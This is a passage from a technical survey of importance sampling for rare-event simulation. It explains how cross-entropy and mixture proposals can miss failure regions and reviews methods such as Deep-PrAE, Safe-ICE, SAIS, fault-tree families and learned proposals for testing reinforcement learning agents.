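The divergence is Kullback–Leibler, which the cross-entropy method minimises. The one-sided proposal has the largest divergence of the four, so an exact fit would never produce it instead of plain simulation.

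A search with a limited number of draws can still end up there. Suppose it has reached mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the tester refits both parameters. An exact refit would return to mean 0 and standard deviation 3.29 in one step, because failures below −3 carry huge weights. But with 1,000 draws, the chance that any fall below −3 is about one in a million, so the refit almost certainly uses only failures above 3. It then gives a mean of about 3.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.27, which makes draws below −3 even less likely in the next round.

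Owen shows that a search can lose a failure region in this way even from a balanced start. Two independent standard normal variables produce a failure if either exceeds 6. The search starts at (0, 0), adjusts only the two means, and runs for ten rounds of 1,000 draws. An exact fit would put the mean near (3.1, 3.1), halfway between the two failure regions, where only about 0.35% of draws fail. In Owen's run, the mean moves towards one region, and the estimated failure probability is about half the true value. When failure requires both variables to exceed 6, the same search moves the mean in the right direction.

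The region is therefore lost through the family's fixed shape or through too few draws during the search, and not through the cross-entropy criterion.

### Dominating points

For Gaussian conditions, there is a geometric test of whether a set of centres is enough. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, build on it for systems whose inner workings the tester can't analyse. Suppose the conditions follow a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions. The most probable failure is then the one closest to the origin. If a is that point, a Gaussian centred there with the nominal variance gives another failure x the weight

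W(x) = exp(−|a|²/2 − a·(x − a)).

If x lies on or beyond the plane through a that is perpendicular to the line from the origin to a, then a·(x − a) is at least zero, so the weight is at most exp(−|a|²/2). On the near side, the weight grows exponentially with distance from the plane. A set of dominating points is a smallest set for which every failure lies on or beyond the plane of at least one point. In the opening example, the points are 3 and −3, since no failure below −3 lies beyond the "plane" at 3.

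The number of dominating points can differ from the number of failure regions. A convex failure set that excludes the origin has one dominating point. If failure means that either of two variables exceeds 3, the failure region is connected but has two dominating points, (3, 0) and (0, 3). If failure means being more than 3 units from the origin, every point on the circle of radius 3 is a dominating point.

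Arief and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a mixture with one Gaussian at each dominating point is efficient. They also analyze a case where a point is missing. Failure is X above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is a single Gaussian with mean γ and variance 1. They prove that the ratio of the variance to the squared mean, which they call the relative error, grows exponentially with γ. But if the number of draws grows only polynomially in γ, the estimate settles close to the upper side's probability alone and the ratio calculated from the sample grows at most polynomially, so the tester sees no sign that the estimate leaves out the lower side.

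The theorem includes cases where the missing side is the more likely one. With γ = 3 and k = 0.8, the lower limit is −2.4, and failures below it make up 86% of the total. Only about one in 30 million draws from the proposal lands there, so the tester would usually report about a seventh of the true risk. This could happen if the tester started the search from a known crash and never looked for a more probable one.

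### Two simulated tests

Arief and colleagues tried several methods on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points. One version of the problem had a failure probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. They could calculate a reference value because they knew the shape of the failure set and could place a Gaussian at each dominating point.

The cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of the points. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, while the reported relative error stayed below 5% in all but the rarest version. That percentage uses a different definition of relative error from the table above, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages there. Multilevel splitting, which moves a population of samples towards failure through rising thresholds, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method was accurate with a mixture of two Gaussians. Both cross-entropy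 runs used the same criterion, so changing the proposal family was enough to correct the underestimate.

In their other test, an automated car followed a human-driven car for 60 seconds. Every four seconds a Gaussian random number changed the human driver's acceleration, which gave the test 15 dimensions. The automated car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations for keeping a safe distance. A crash meant the distance between the cars fell below zero.

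Nobody knew the true crash probability in this test, and plain simulation produced no crashes. The single Gaussian and multilevel splitting both gave stable estimates. A cross-entropy search with 64 Gaussians and a version of the repair described below both gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues infer that the stable estimates were too low, because the methods that gave higher ones could also underestimate. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than in the two-dimensional test, where they measured the error directly. An importance sampling estimate can also be too high by chance if a few draws have large weights.

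### An upper bound and its price

Their fix, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the exact value. It uses the search samples to draw a boundary around everything that might be a failure, then estimates the probability of that larger set.

The boundary depends on orthogonal monotonicity, the assumption that if a condition causes a failure, every condition at least as extreme in all variables does too. Suppose a car is safe when the vehicle ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the road is 20% more slippery than usual. Under this assumption, the car is also safe when the vehicle ahead brakes more gently and the road is less slippery. Each safe run therefore rules out failures in a rectangle of milder conditions, so the union of these rectangles contains no failures.

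Deep-PrAE turns this into an estimate in two stages:

1. Collect samples with any search method, label each as a failure or safe, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Then adjust the network's threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles.
2. Treat everything else as a possible failure. Find the most probable point in this set, remove the part of the set beyond that point's plane, and repeat until nothing remains. Then sample from an equal mixture of Gaussians centred at the points found.

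The network makes the second stage manageable. If the tester skipped the network and treated everything outside the rectangles as a possible failure, the jagged edge would create many unnecessary dominating points. In one version of the driving test, the rectangles alone gave 5,644 points, compared with 42 for the network. The network's boundary also consists of flat pieces, so an integer-programming solver can find each point.

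In the two-dimensional test, the upper bounds held even though the initial samples came from the single-Gaussian search that had missed half the risk. The method could recover the missing region because no safe run had ruled it out. A poorly trained network makes the upper bound too high but doesn't invalidate it. A lower bound, which counts only conditions at least as extreme as an observed failure, shows how wide the gap between the two bounds is.

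This requires knowing which direction is dangerous for every variable. If the tester in the opening example treats larger X as more extreme, then after a safe run at 0 they will count everything below 0 as safe, including the failures below −3. The upper bound could then be close to 0.00135, which is again half the true risk. Treating positive and negative values separately would avoid this, but the tester would first have to suspect that both directions are dangerous.

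For some hazards, more extreme conditions are safer. A road can be more slippery just below freezing, when a film of water covers the ice, than at −15 °C. Suppose a tester counts colder weather as more extreme and the car stops safely at −15 °C. Deep-PrAE would then classify the milder temperatures as safe, including the one at which the car would slide off the road. The tester could replace temperature with measured grip, but this again requires knowing how the hazard works.

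For the driving test, Arief and colleagues checked the assumption by plotting pairs of the first five variables while holding the others constant. The crashes looked monotone in these plots, but they can't establish monotonicity in all 15 dimensions. Arief and colleagues describe the test as close to monotone, so the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee the bound there. For other tasks, they suggest learning a transformation that makes the failures monotone, but leave this to future work.

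### When a missed point does no harm

Finding every dominating point can be impractical. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, estimated how often small random changes to the pixels of a handwritten digit made a neural network misread it. The image had 784 pixels, and after a week of computing they had found 100 dominating points, with possibly many more left. Yet estimates using between 1 and 41 points were nearly identical, and they agreed with plain simulation wherever it could produce an answer. Adding points tended to widen the confidence intervals because the extra Gaussians took draws away from the most important one.

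All four researchers had also worked on Deep-PrAE. Like Choi and Glynn, they later argued that variance is too strict a test. They instead ask whether the estimate is close to the truth with high probability, without the number of draws growing exponentially as the failure becomes rarer.

Let s be the missed region's share of the true failure probability, and q the probability that one draw from the proposal lands there. Let V be the variance of one draw divided by the squared mean, calculated for the covered region alone. Bai and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimate differs from the truth by a fraction of at most

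√(V / (n(ε − nq))) + s,

provided nq is smaller than ε. More draws reduce the first term but leave s unchanged.

If the lower limit in the opening example moves from −3 to −4, the proposal centred at 3 misses only 2.3% of the risk. With 10,000 draws and ε = 0.05, the formula guarantees an error of at most about 11%, and the actual error is usually nearer 3%. At −5 the missing share is 0.02%, far below the sampling error. When both limits are equally far from zero, s is one half, and the estimate is right only to an order of magnitude.

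Bai and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of light-tailed problems, tilting towards the single most probable failure is enough if no other dominating point is equally probable to leading exponential order. If there are ties, the proposal must include every tied point. The result applies in the limit as failures become rarer, and the share of the risk that a single tilt misses may shrink slowly. In one of their experiments, a random walk of ten steps failed if it crossed a limit at any step. The regions belonging to the nine less probable dominating points held 26% of the risk when the failure probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁴, and still held 15% when it was about 9 × 10⁻⁸.

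Even so, the estimate from one Gaussian was close to the estimate from ten. In the more common case, the estimates were 3.11 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.20 × 10⁻⁴, a difference well within the error bars. A walk that crosses at step nine looks much like one that crosses at step ten, so the single Gaussian reached these neighbouring regions in about 1.3% of draws, and the importance weights restored their share of the estimate. In the rarer case, using all ten points more than doubled the width of the confidence interval.

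A missed point therefore does little harm to the estimate if its region holds a negligible share of the risk or is close enough for the existing proposal to reach regularly. In the two-dimensional test, the missed region held about half the risk and the proposal almost never reached it. The reassuring theorem also assumes that the tester has found the most probable failure, which isn't true if the search stopped at a less probable one, as in the example with a lower limit at −2.4. Bai and colleagues themselves call the older criteria "safer" where finding all the points is feasible. A region with a tiny share of the risk can still matter if its failures are much worse, as in the two-sided sum.

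### What diagnostics can reveal

Effective sample size is a common check on uneven weights. For weights w₁, …, wₙ it is

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one of them dominates. This check exposed Owen's first proposal for the software project.

In the opening example, the effective sample size depends on which draws the tester includes. For the roughly 5,000 failing draws it is about 2,300, which looks healthy. Over all 10,000 draws it is usually only a few dozen, which looks alarming, but the low figure comes from the large weights on harmless draws near 0, not from the missing side. Those weights would be exactly the same if values below −3 were safe, and then the proposal would be excellent. Even the equal mixture, which gives the right answer, has an effective sample size of only about 300 over all its draws. Owen points out that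 the effective sample size formula treats the weights as fixed, although in importance sampling they are linked to the outcomes.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, a longer treatment of Deep-PrAE, that standard diagnostic checks can miss large errors of this kind. To find a region the proposal misses, the tester needs draws from another source.

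One source is the nominal distribution, which supplies a fixed share of the draws in what Owen calls a defensive mixture. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10. In the opening example, 10,000 draws would have a 74% chance of including at least one below −3. One such draw would raise the estimate from about 0.00135 to 0.00235 and the reported relative error from about 2% to more than 40%, which would be hard to overlook. But if the limits were at 6 and −6, the tester would need about ten billion draws to expect one on the lower side. The weights would still be bounded, but the mixture would find the missing region no faster than plain simulation using only the draws from the nominal distribution.

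Repeating the search with new random numbers takes less computation for very rare failures. In Owen's example with two variables, the search should be equally likely to head towards either kind of failure, so five independent searches would all find the same kind only about one time in 16. But the tester would have to compare where the failures lie, because all five estimates would be close to 10⁻⁹ and each would miss half the risk. If one region is much easier to reach than the others, every search may end there and miss the rest.

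## Mixture proposals when the number of failure regions is unknown

Two Gaussians were enough to correct the 50% underestimate in Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional test, where the researchers knew there were two dominating points. A tester who doesn't know how many there are has to guess the number of components and hope the search puts at least one in every failure region.

### Fitting a mixture

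A mixture of K components has the density q(x) = Σₖ πₖqₖ(x), where the shares πₖ add up to 1. In each round of the cross-entropy method, the tester refits it by maximising Σ wᵢ ln q(xᵢ). The weight wᵢ is the likelihood ratio if the draw xᵢ was dangerous enough to keep, and zero otherwise. Because q is now a sum inside a logarithm, matching moments no longer solves the problem in one step. Weighted expectation-maximisation alternates between two easier steps until the fit stops improving:

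1. Divide each draw among the components according to how likely each was to produce it: rᵢₖ = πₖqₖ(xᵢ) / Σⱼ πⱼqⱼ(xᵢ).
2. Refit each component to its portion of the draws. Its share becomes Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ / Σᵢ wᵢ, and the mean of a Gaussian component becomes Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖxᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢrᵢₖ. The variance uses the same weights.

A single Gaussian was densest at 0 for the two clusters of dangerous draws at −4 and +4. Suppose a mixture starts instead with two equal components at −1 and +1, both with variance 1. The component at +1 receives 99.97% of the weight of each draw at +4, so a single pass moves the means almost exactly to −4 and +4.

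If the search has found only the cluster at +4, both components move there, including the one that started at −1. Each new mean is an average of the retained draws, so no component can move to a region until some draw there has failed or come close to failing. Adding components to the fit describes the known failures in more detail but doesn't extend the search to new regions.

### A test with three failure regions

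Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, used a test in which this limitation matters. There are two independent standard normal variables, and the system fails if either

u₂ ≥ z − 1 + exp(−u₁²/10) + (u₁/5)⁴ or u₁u₂ ≥ z²/2.

The first condition gives a failure region at the top of the plane. The second gives one at the upper right and another at the lower left, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The most probable failures are (0, z), (z/√2, z/√2) and (−z/√2, −z/√2), all at distance z from the origin. The top and upper-right regions overlap, while the lower-left region is separate from both. It accounts for about 27% of the failure probability at z = 3 and 23% at z = 4.5, where the total failure probability is about one in 100,000.

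Gao and Karniadakis write that the third region becomes easy to overlook as z rises because the safety margin changes abruptly near it. The margin is the smaller of the two amounts by which the conditions fall short, and it equals z at the origin. When z = 4.5, moving straight from the origin towards the lower-left region first raises the margin to about 6.2, so the conditions on the way look safer than the starting point. The margin drops below 4.5 again only at a distance of about 3.4. When z = 3, it rises only to 3.8 and is back at 3 after a distance of 1.7. Among 1,000 nominal draws, about 28 would go far enough in this direction to look more dangerous than the origin when z = 3. The expected number is 0.3 when z = 4.5, so most searches would start without any sign that the region exists.

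Gao and Karniadakis use improved cross-entropy (ICE) as the standard method in their comparison. ICE keeps every draw and gives it a smooth weight that depends on its margin, whereas the original cross-entropy method discards every draw below a threshold. Each mixture component concentrates its draws around one direction and one distance from the origin. They ran each method 50 times with 1,000 draws per round and compared the average estimate with the result of a plain simulation of 10⁸ draws. The table gives the error of that average, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

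| z | ICE, 3 components | ICE, 6 components | Safe-ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.4% (61%) | 6.4% (20%) | 0.3% (5%) |
| 3.5 | 15.1% (32%) | 15.8% (14%) | 1.0% (6%) |
| 4.0 | 22.6% (18%) | 26.6% (19%) | 3.8% (10%) |
| 4.5 | 24.2% (7%) | 30.9% (32%) | 8.4% (15%) |

With three components, ICE is 24% off at z = 4.5. This is almost exactly the lower-left region's share of the risk, so nearly every run seems to have missed the region completely. The runs also agree better as the error grows, because their estimates disagree when only some of them find the region, and that disagreement disappears when they all miss it. Repeating the search would have exposed the problem in Owen's example with two variables, but here a tester would see a spread of 7% and probably feel reassured.

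Gao and Karniadakis's method, Safe-ICE, begins by drawing distances from a heavy-tailed distribution. In two dimensions, the chance of a distance beyond r falls only like r⁻⁴, so early draws go much farther out than under a Gaussian. The share of heavy-tailed draws shrinks towards zero as the search approaches the failure regions.

Safe-ICE also starts with 20 components and removes those it doesn't need. After each fitting step it adds

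β πₖ (ln πₖ − Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ)

to the share of component k, and deletes the component if the result is zero or less. This takes from small components and gives to large ones. With β = 0.3, shares of 90% and 10% become 96% and 4% in one step. The algorithm reduces β when shares are changing quickly and limits it when one component dominates.

At z = 4.5, Safe-ICE needed 2.2 rounds on average, compared with 3.7 for ICE with three components and 5.0 with six. Safe-ICE's error of 8.4% is still larger than chance would easily explain, and both the error and the spread are consistent with about a third of the runs having missed the lower-left region.

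The design can still miss a failure region, because the heavy tail applies only to distance and directions come from the same fitted components as before. Once all of those components point away from a region, longer distances don't help. The penalty also can't distinguish a redundant component from one that covers a small but real region. Gao and Karniadakis tested the two changes only together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

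Removing components has a clear benefit in the test with four failure regions. In the version where failure is rarest, two of the regions hold more than 99% of the risk. ICE had an error of 3.7% with two components and 58% with four, and the four-component estimates varied by about 100% between runs. Safe-ICE had an error of 1.5%. Adding components to ICE as a precaution can therefore make the estimate much worse.

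### Keeping several proposals apart

Safe-ICE begins with many components and lets them compete, whereas subset adaptive importance sampling (SAIS), presented in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025), tries to keep one proposal from dominating. SAIS runs several Gaussian proposals at once. It selects the most dangerous tenth of each proposal's retained draws and sets the next threshold from the combined selection, so proposals in less dangerous areas still influence the threshold. It then assigns every draw to the proposal with the highest density at that point and refits each proposal to the draws assigned to it.

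Helal and Elvira compared SAIS with cross-entropy population Monte Carlo (CE-PMC), which also adapts several proposals. They used the same three-region test with z = 3, and a version of the four-region test with a failure probability of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The table gives the root-mean-square relative error over 100 runs, with 200 draws per proposal in each round.

| Test | Method | 2 proposals | 4 proposals | 6 proposals |
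|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three regions | CE-PMC | 77% | 52% | 37% |
| Three regions | SAIS | 21% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Four regions | CE-PMC | 302% | 453% | 180% |
| Four regions | SAIS | 34% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

SAIS needs at least as many proposals as there are failure regions. In the three-region test, raising the number of draws from 50 to 200 per proposal cut the error from 16% to 4% with four proposals, but only from 28% to 21% with two. In the four-region test, Helal and Elvira report that two proposals settle on the two most probable failures. The other two regions account for about 40% of the risk, which is close to the 34% error in that test.

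CE-PMC found only the two likelier regions even with four proposals. Missing regions can't be its only problem, because that alone makes an estimate at most 100% too low. Errors of several hundred per cent must come from estimates that were far too high, probably because a few draws had very large weights.

The comparison with Safe-ICE is incomplete because Helal and Elvira stopped at z = 3, where the lower-left region is still easy to notice. The failure probability there is 0.0035, high enough for plain simulation to be competitive. Four SAIS proposals with 200 draws each use about 8,000 runs in ten rounds. Plain simulation with 8,000 runs would have a relative error of about 19%, which is worse than SAIS but better than CE-PMC, and it doesn't favour any region. Nobody has reported how SAIS performs at z = 4.5, where ICE fails.

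### A fixed share of nominal draws

A tester can turn any of these proposals into the defensive mixture that Owen describes. With a fixed share δ of draws from the nominal distribution f, its density is

g_δ(x) = δf(x) + (1 − δ)g(x).

Since g(x) can't be negative, g_δ(x) is at least δf(x), and every weight satisfies

W(x) = f(x) / g_δ(x) ≤ 1/δ.

Multiplying by W once more gives the bound E[Z²] ≤ E[Z]/δ = p/δ. For δ = 0.1, the mixture's second moment is therefore at most ten times that of plain simulation. Because g_δ is also at least (1 − δ)g, the mixture's second moment is at most 1/(1 − δ) times that of the original proposal, an increase of no more than 11% for δ = 0.1.

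A defensive share protects the tester against a proposal that has become too narrow. In the example with failures beyond ±3, a refit using only upper-side failures produced a Gaussian with mean 3.28 and standard deviation 0.27. Under that proposal, a draw at 6 would have a weight of more than 10¹³, and the variance is infinite even for the upper side alone. A defensive share of 10% would prevent both the extreme weight and the infinite variance.

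Bounded weights do little to find a missing region, as the example with limits at 6 and −6 showed. If the region has a nominal probability of one in a million and the other components almost never reach it, an experiment with 10,000 draws and δ = 0.1 has a 0.1% chance of hitting it.

The region therefore adds nothing to the estimate in 999 out of 1,000 experiments. In the remaining one, a single draw of weight 10 adds 10/10,000, or 0.001, which is a thousand times the region's true probability. The region's contribution is correct only on average over many experiments.

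A wider defensive component can do much better. If the missing region is everything below −4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million, the tester could draw the 10% from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3. About 57 of 10,000 draws would then land in the region, all with weights of about 0.001 or less. The tester needs to know only that the hazard may lie far out, not on which side.

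### The effect of dimension

Widening works for one variable but quickly becomes expensive for many. Suppose the tester widens every variable to a standard deviation of 3 because any of them might matter, while the missing failure depends on only one. Each variable that doesn't matter still adds noise to the weights, and multiplies the missing region's second moment by

3/√(2 − 1/9) ≈ 2.18.

Ten such variables increase it about 2,500 times, and 20 increase it about six million times.

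Searching in random directions also gets harder as the dimension grows. In two dimensions, a random direction is within 45° of a given one a quarter of the time. In 20 dimensions, this happens about once in 6,000 times. A few randomly placed components would probably cover the plane, but in 20 dimensions nearly all of them would start far from any particular failure region.

Even a proposal centred at exactly the right point can produce very few failures. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, studied a failure that requires all d variables to exceed their limits. The failure set has one dominating point, at its corner, so one exponential tilt is asymptotically efficient. But under the tilt each variable exceeds its limit only half the time, so if the variables are independent, a draw lands in the failure set with probability 2⁻ᵈ, or about one in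 a million for d = 20.

If each limit is 3 standard deviations above the mean, the ratio E[Z²]/p² is 4.39ᵈ. Achieving a relative error of 10% then takes about 160,000 draws for five variables and 7 × 10¹⁴ for 20. More generally, Bai, Dieker and Lam show that the ratio grows like γ^(d/2), where γ measures how rare the failure is. This growth is slower than exponential in γ, as asymptotic efficiency requires, but the estimator is useless in practice if d is large.

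The mixture methods have had only limited testing in high dimensions. Gao and Karniadakis tested Safe-ICE with up to 20 variables and two failure regions on opposite sides, and it still performed well. They warn that the heavy tail loses its value in high dimensions, because normal draws concentrate on a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the origin. Failures also lie close to that shell, so draws at much larger distances are mostly wasted.

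Helal and Elvira tested a problem with up to 100 variables, where failure occurs when the scaled sum of the variables exceeds 3.5. For 80 variables, SAIS without recycling earlier samples estimated 2.13 × 10⁻⁴, close to the true 2.33 × 10⁻⁴, while CE-PMC gave about twice the true value. But this problem has a single failure region with a flat boundary. Their tests with many regions used only two dimensions, so the results don't cover the harder case of many regions in many dimensions.

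### Listing the ways to fail from the problem's structure

If the tester can't rely on sampling to find every failure region, they need a list of the regions from another source. The definition of failure sometimes provides one, but it may be far too long to use.

Song and Fellouris (2025), in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Wrong Exit Probabilities over Combinatorially Many Rare Regions*, extend Siegmund's problem from one running total to d of them. Each total adds up evidence about one question and drifts downwards on average. The procedure stops when all the totals are outside their intervals at the same time, and it makes an error if any of them is above its upper limit. Any non-empty subset of the totals can end above their upper limits, which gives 2ᵈ − 1 failure regions, or more than 10¹² for d = 40. A mixture with one tilt for each region would be asymptotically efficient, but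 it would have too many weights to compute directly.

A much smaller mixture can work because one tilt can serve many regions. Suppose the steps are independent and normal with mean −1/2 and variance 1, and the limits are −b and b. Siegmund's tilt for total k reverses its drift and gives a run the weight exp(−Sₖ), where Sₖ is that total's final value. An equal mixture of the d tilts gives the weight

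d / Σₖ exp(Sₖ).

Whenever an error occurs, at least one total ends above b, so the weight is at most d exp(−b). Forty tilts therefore bound the weights in all 10¹² regions, including those in which several totals end above b. The error probability also shrinks like exp(−b), so the mixture is asymptotically efficient.

When the totals are correlated or have different distributions, the tester must first guess which regions are most probable. Song and Fellouris say this guess should come from "application-specific intuition". In their problem, they expect the most likely error to be a single total ending at the top. They then add tilts that each cover many of the remaining regions, and check that every region left out contributes little enough to the second moment. For 50 correlated normal totals with equal limits, a mixture of 100 tilts passes the check for correlations up to 0.45, and a mixture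 of 1,275 tilts passes for correlations up to 0.54.

In simulations using the mixtures, with 400 independent totals and 100,000 runs, the estimated relative error stayed below 2% for probabilities as small as 10⁻⁹.

The intuition is wrong in one example with 50 independent totals, where the upper limit is 250 times closer to zero than the lower one. For one total to end alone at the top, it has to stay there while the other 49 fall to the distant lower limit. It is more likely that all 50 end at the top. The check catches this mistake because it can't succeed if a region outside the guess is more probable than those inside it. Adding one tilt for the case in which all 50 rise makes the mixture efficient. But the check requires a formula for the steps and the geometry of every region, either to prove a bound for all of them at once or to exploit a symmetry.

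Song and Fellouris also prove that an asymptotically efficient mixture of tilts must include the tilt for every region that ties for most probable. If failure means that exactly half of 40 interchangeable totals end at the top, more than 10¹¹ regions tie, which is too many to include in a mixture. The failure probability may still be easy to estimate, because a tester can estimate the probability of one region with its own tilt and multiply by the number of regions. This works only if the totals are interchangeable.

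### Listing the ways to fail from a fault tree

Before they start sampling, engineers often have a list of the ways a system can fail. Such a list can come from a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of broken parts cause failure. From the tree, engineers can derive the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of parts that cause a failure by breaking together, and the minimal path sets, the smallest groups that keep the system running as long as all their parts work.

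In *Adaptive importance sampling based on fault tree analysis*, Chennetier, Chraibi and colleagues used such lists to build families for the cross-entropy method. They modelled a pool that cools spent nuclear fuel. Its 15 components include three cooling lines, two water sources, a main power supply and three diesel generators. If cooling stops for long enough, the water boils, and the system fails when the level falls from 19 to 16 metres. Components break and get repaired at random over 3,600 hours. The system has 8 minimal path sets and 69 minimal cut sets.

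Their path-set family counts how many path sets contain at least one broken part. If the count is m, the state has the importance

U = exp[(θ₁ + … + θₘ)²],

and the sampler multiplies the nominal rate of each breakdown or repair by the ratio of U after the event to U before it. Suppose every θ is 0.3 and nothing has broken yet. The first diesel generator belongs to one path set, so its breakdown rate rises by a factor of exp(0.09), or 9%. The main water source belongs to six, so its rate rises by a factor of exp(3.24), or about 26. The cross-entropy method then has to fit at most eight numbers, and the fault tree determines which parts they affect.

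| Method | Runs | Estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | 95% confidence interval (× 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 10,000,000 | 1.77 | 1.51 to 2.03 |
| Number of broken parts | 10,000 | 1.79 | 1.37 to 2.22 |
| Minimal cut sets | 10,000 | 1.50 | 1.10 to 1.90 |
| Minimal path sets | 10,000 | 1.99 | 1.96 to 2.03 |

The path-set family was by far the most precise. The cut-set family used an equally complete description of the same system but did little better than counting broken parts, and its interval lies entirely below the path-set family's. Chennetier and colleagues suggest that path sets suit highly redundant systems. A complete list of failure modes therefore doesn't guarantee a good proposal, because the family must also turn the list into suitable breakdown rates.

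The method requires a complete list of cut sets. Producing one is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every large system, though Chennetier and colleagues could do it by hand for the pool. The system must also be coherent, meaning that breaking another part never repairs it. If the engineers overlook a cut set, the sampler can still produce that combination of breakdowns but isn't guided toward it. However, the pool wall isn't one of the 15 components, so no run contains a crack in it.

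### Solving for the most probable failures

If failure has an explicit formula, the tester can sometimes calculate all the most probable failures without sampling. Suppose the conditions are standard normal and failure means h(x) ≤ 0. In each region, the most probable failure is the boundary point closest to the origin. If h is smooth there and its gradient isn't zero, Lagrange's condition for a closest point gives

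h(x) = 0 and x = λ∇h(x) for some number λ.

For the condition u₁u₂ ≥ z²/2 in the three-region test, these equations become u₁u₂ = z²/2, u₁ = λu₂ and u₂ = λu₁. The last two give λ² = 1. Since u₁u₂ is positive, u₁ and u₂ are equal, so the only solutions are (z/√2, z/√2) and (−z/√2, −z/√2). The calculation finds the lower-left region as easily as the upper-right one, although ICE almost always missed the lower-left region at z = 4.5.

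When h is a polynomial, algebra software can find every solution if there are finitely many. For other formulas, such as the one with an exponential in the same test, a program can divide a chosen box into small cells and calculate a guaranteed range for the equations on each cell. It discards a cell only if the range rules out a solution there, and splits the others further. Some of the points it finds won't be most probable failures, but it can't miss any that are inside the box.

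The tester can also bound the risk outside the searched region. In two dimensions, the probability of being more than 6 units from the origin is exp(−18), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. At z = 4.5, searching the square from −6 to 6 in both variables therefore leaves out at most 0.15% of the risk. In 20 dimensions, dividing each axis into only ten intervals would give 10²⁰ cells, so such a search works only for a few variables or for formulas with a convenient structure.

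A driving simulator doesn't come with a formula for h, so Deep-PrAE searches a neural network's boundary instead. This search relies on an assumption about which directions are dangerous.

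## Nonparametric and learned proposals

Deep-PrAE uses a neural network to mark where failures may lie, but still draws its samples from Gaussians. A tester can instead learn the whole shape of the proposal from data, without guessing how many Gaussians to use. However, this requires examples of failures, and a reliable system may not have produced any.

### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

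*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) uses failures from earlier in the system's training to supply the missing ones. The paper tests reinforcement learning agents, which learn a task by trial and error from rewards. These agents fail often early in training and rarely at the end, so their training logs contain many failures of weaker versions.

If the tester records only whether the agent failed, the cross-entropy method can't distinguish a near miss from an easy success. Using a weaker agent also helps with this problem, because it turns some of the near misses into failures.

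The method has four steps:

1. Collect the starting conditions and outcomes of the training episodes.
2. Train a neural network to predict r(x), the probability of failure under condition x.
3. To search for failures, draw many conditions from the nominal distribution and run the final agent only on those with the highest r(x).
4. To estimate the failure probability, keep each nominal draw with probability r(x)^α, run the agent on the draws that remain, and weight the results.

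With f for the nominal density, the proposal in step 4 is

g(x) = r(x)^α f(x) / Z, which gives the weight W(x) = Z / r(x)^α.

Z is the average of r(x)^α over the nominal distribution. The tester can calculate it from the network without running the agent. Setting α = 0 gives plain simulation, and larger values rely more on the network. Suppose the network predicts a failure probability of 0.5 for one condition and 0.0001 for another. With α = 1, the first is 5,000 times as likely to be kept as the second, but with α = 1/2 it is only about 71 times as likely. If the predictions were exactly right, α = 1/2 would give the lowest variance, because the same condition may cause a failure in one run and not in the next.

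Uesato and colleagues tried this on a simulated car and humanoid. Plain simulation sometimes missed failures even with as much computing as training had used. The learned proposal was several orders of magnitude faster. According to DeepMind (2019), where the work was done, it detected failures in minutes that would otherwise have taken days to find or gone unnoticed.

The speed depends on the final agent failing in ways related to how its weaker versions failed. Suppose it has two kinds of failure, each caused by one condition in 100,000. The network was trained on the first kind and assigns it r = 0.5, but assigns everything else, including the second kind, r = 10⁻⁶. With α = 1/2 and 10,000 runs, the tester would see about 70 failures of the first kind. The chance of seeing one of the second kind would be 10%, no better than in plain simulation. The tester would usually estimate half the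 true risk and report a relative error of 12%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

### Do agents keep failing in the same places?

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, developed the idea into a search tool called Indago. It starts from a failure in the training log and repeatedly changes the setting that most increases the predicted risk. In tests on a parking car, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, it found 50% more failures than ranking random candidates as Uesato and colleagues had done, and the failures were more diverse. Biagiola and Tonella state the same assumption, that training failures represent what will challenge the finished agent. They add that some training failures may come from the random actions an agent takes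 to explore.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the logs for the same three tasks by rerunning the final agents under the recorded conditions.

| Task | Conditions re-run | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Failure rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6%, 1.4% |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0%, 6.6% |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5%, 12.8% |

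About 60% of the recorded failures in parking and with the humanoid no longer occurred, and nearly 40% of the recorded failures in driving no longer did. More important for the assumption, the agents now failed under conditions that earlier versions had passed. These new failures made up about 30% of the final agent's failures in parking, more than half with the humanoid and over 40% in driving.

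These figures probably overstate how much the agents' weaknesses changed. Some outcomes would have changed by chance even if the same agent had run twice. A condition the agent now passes may also be close to others it still fails.

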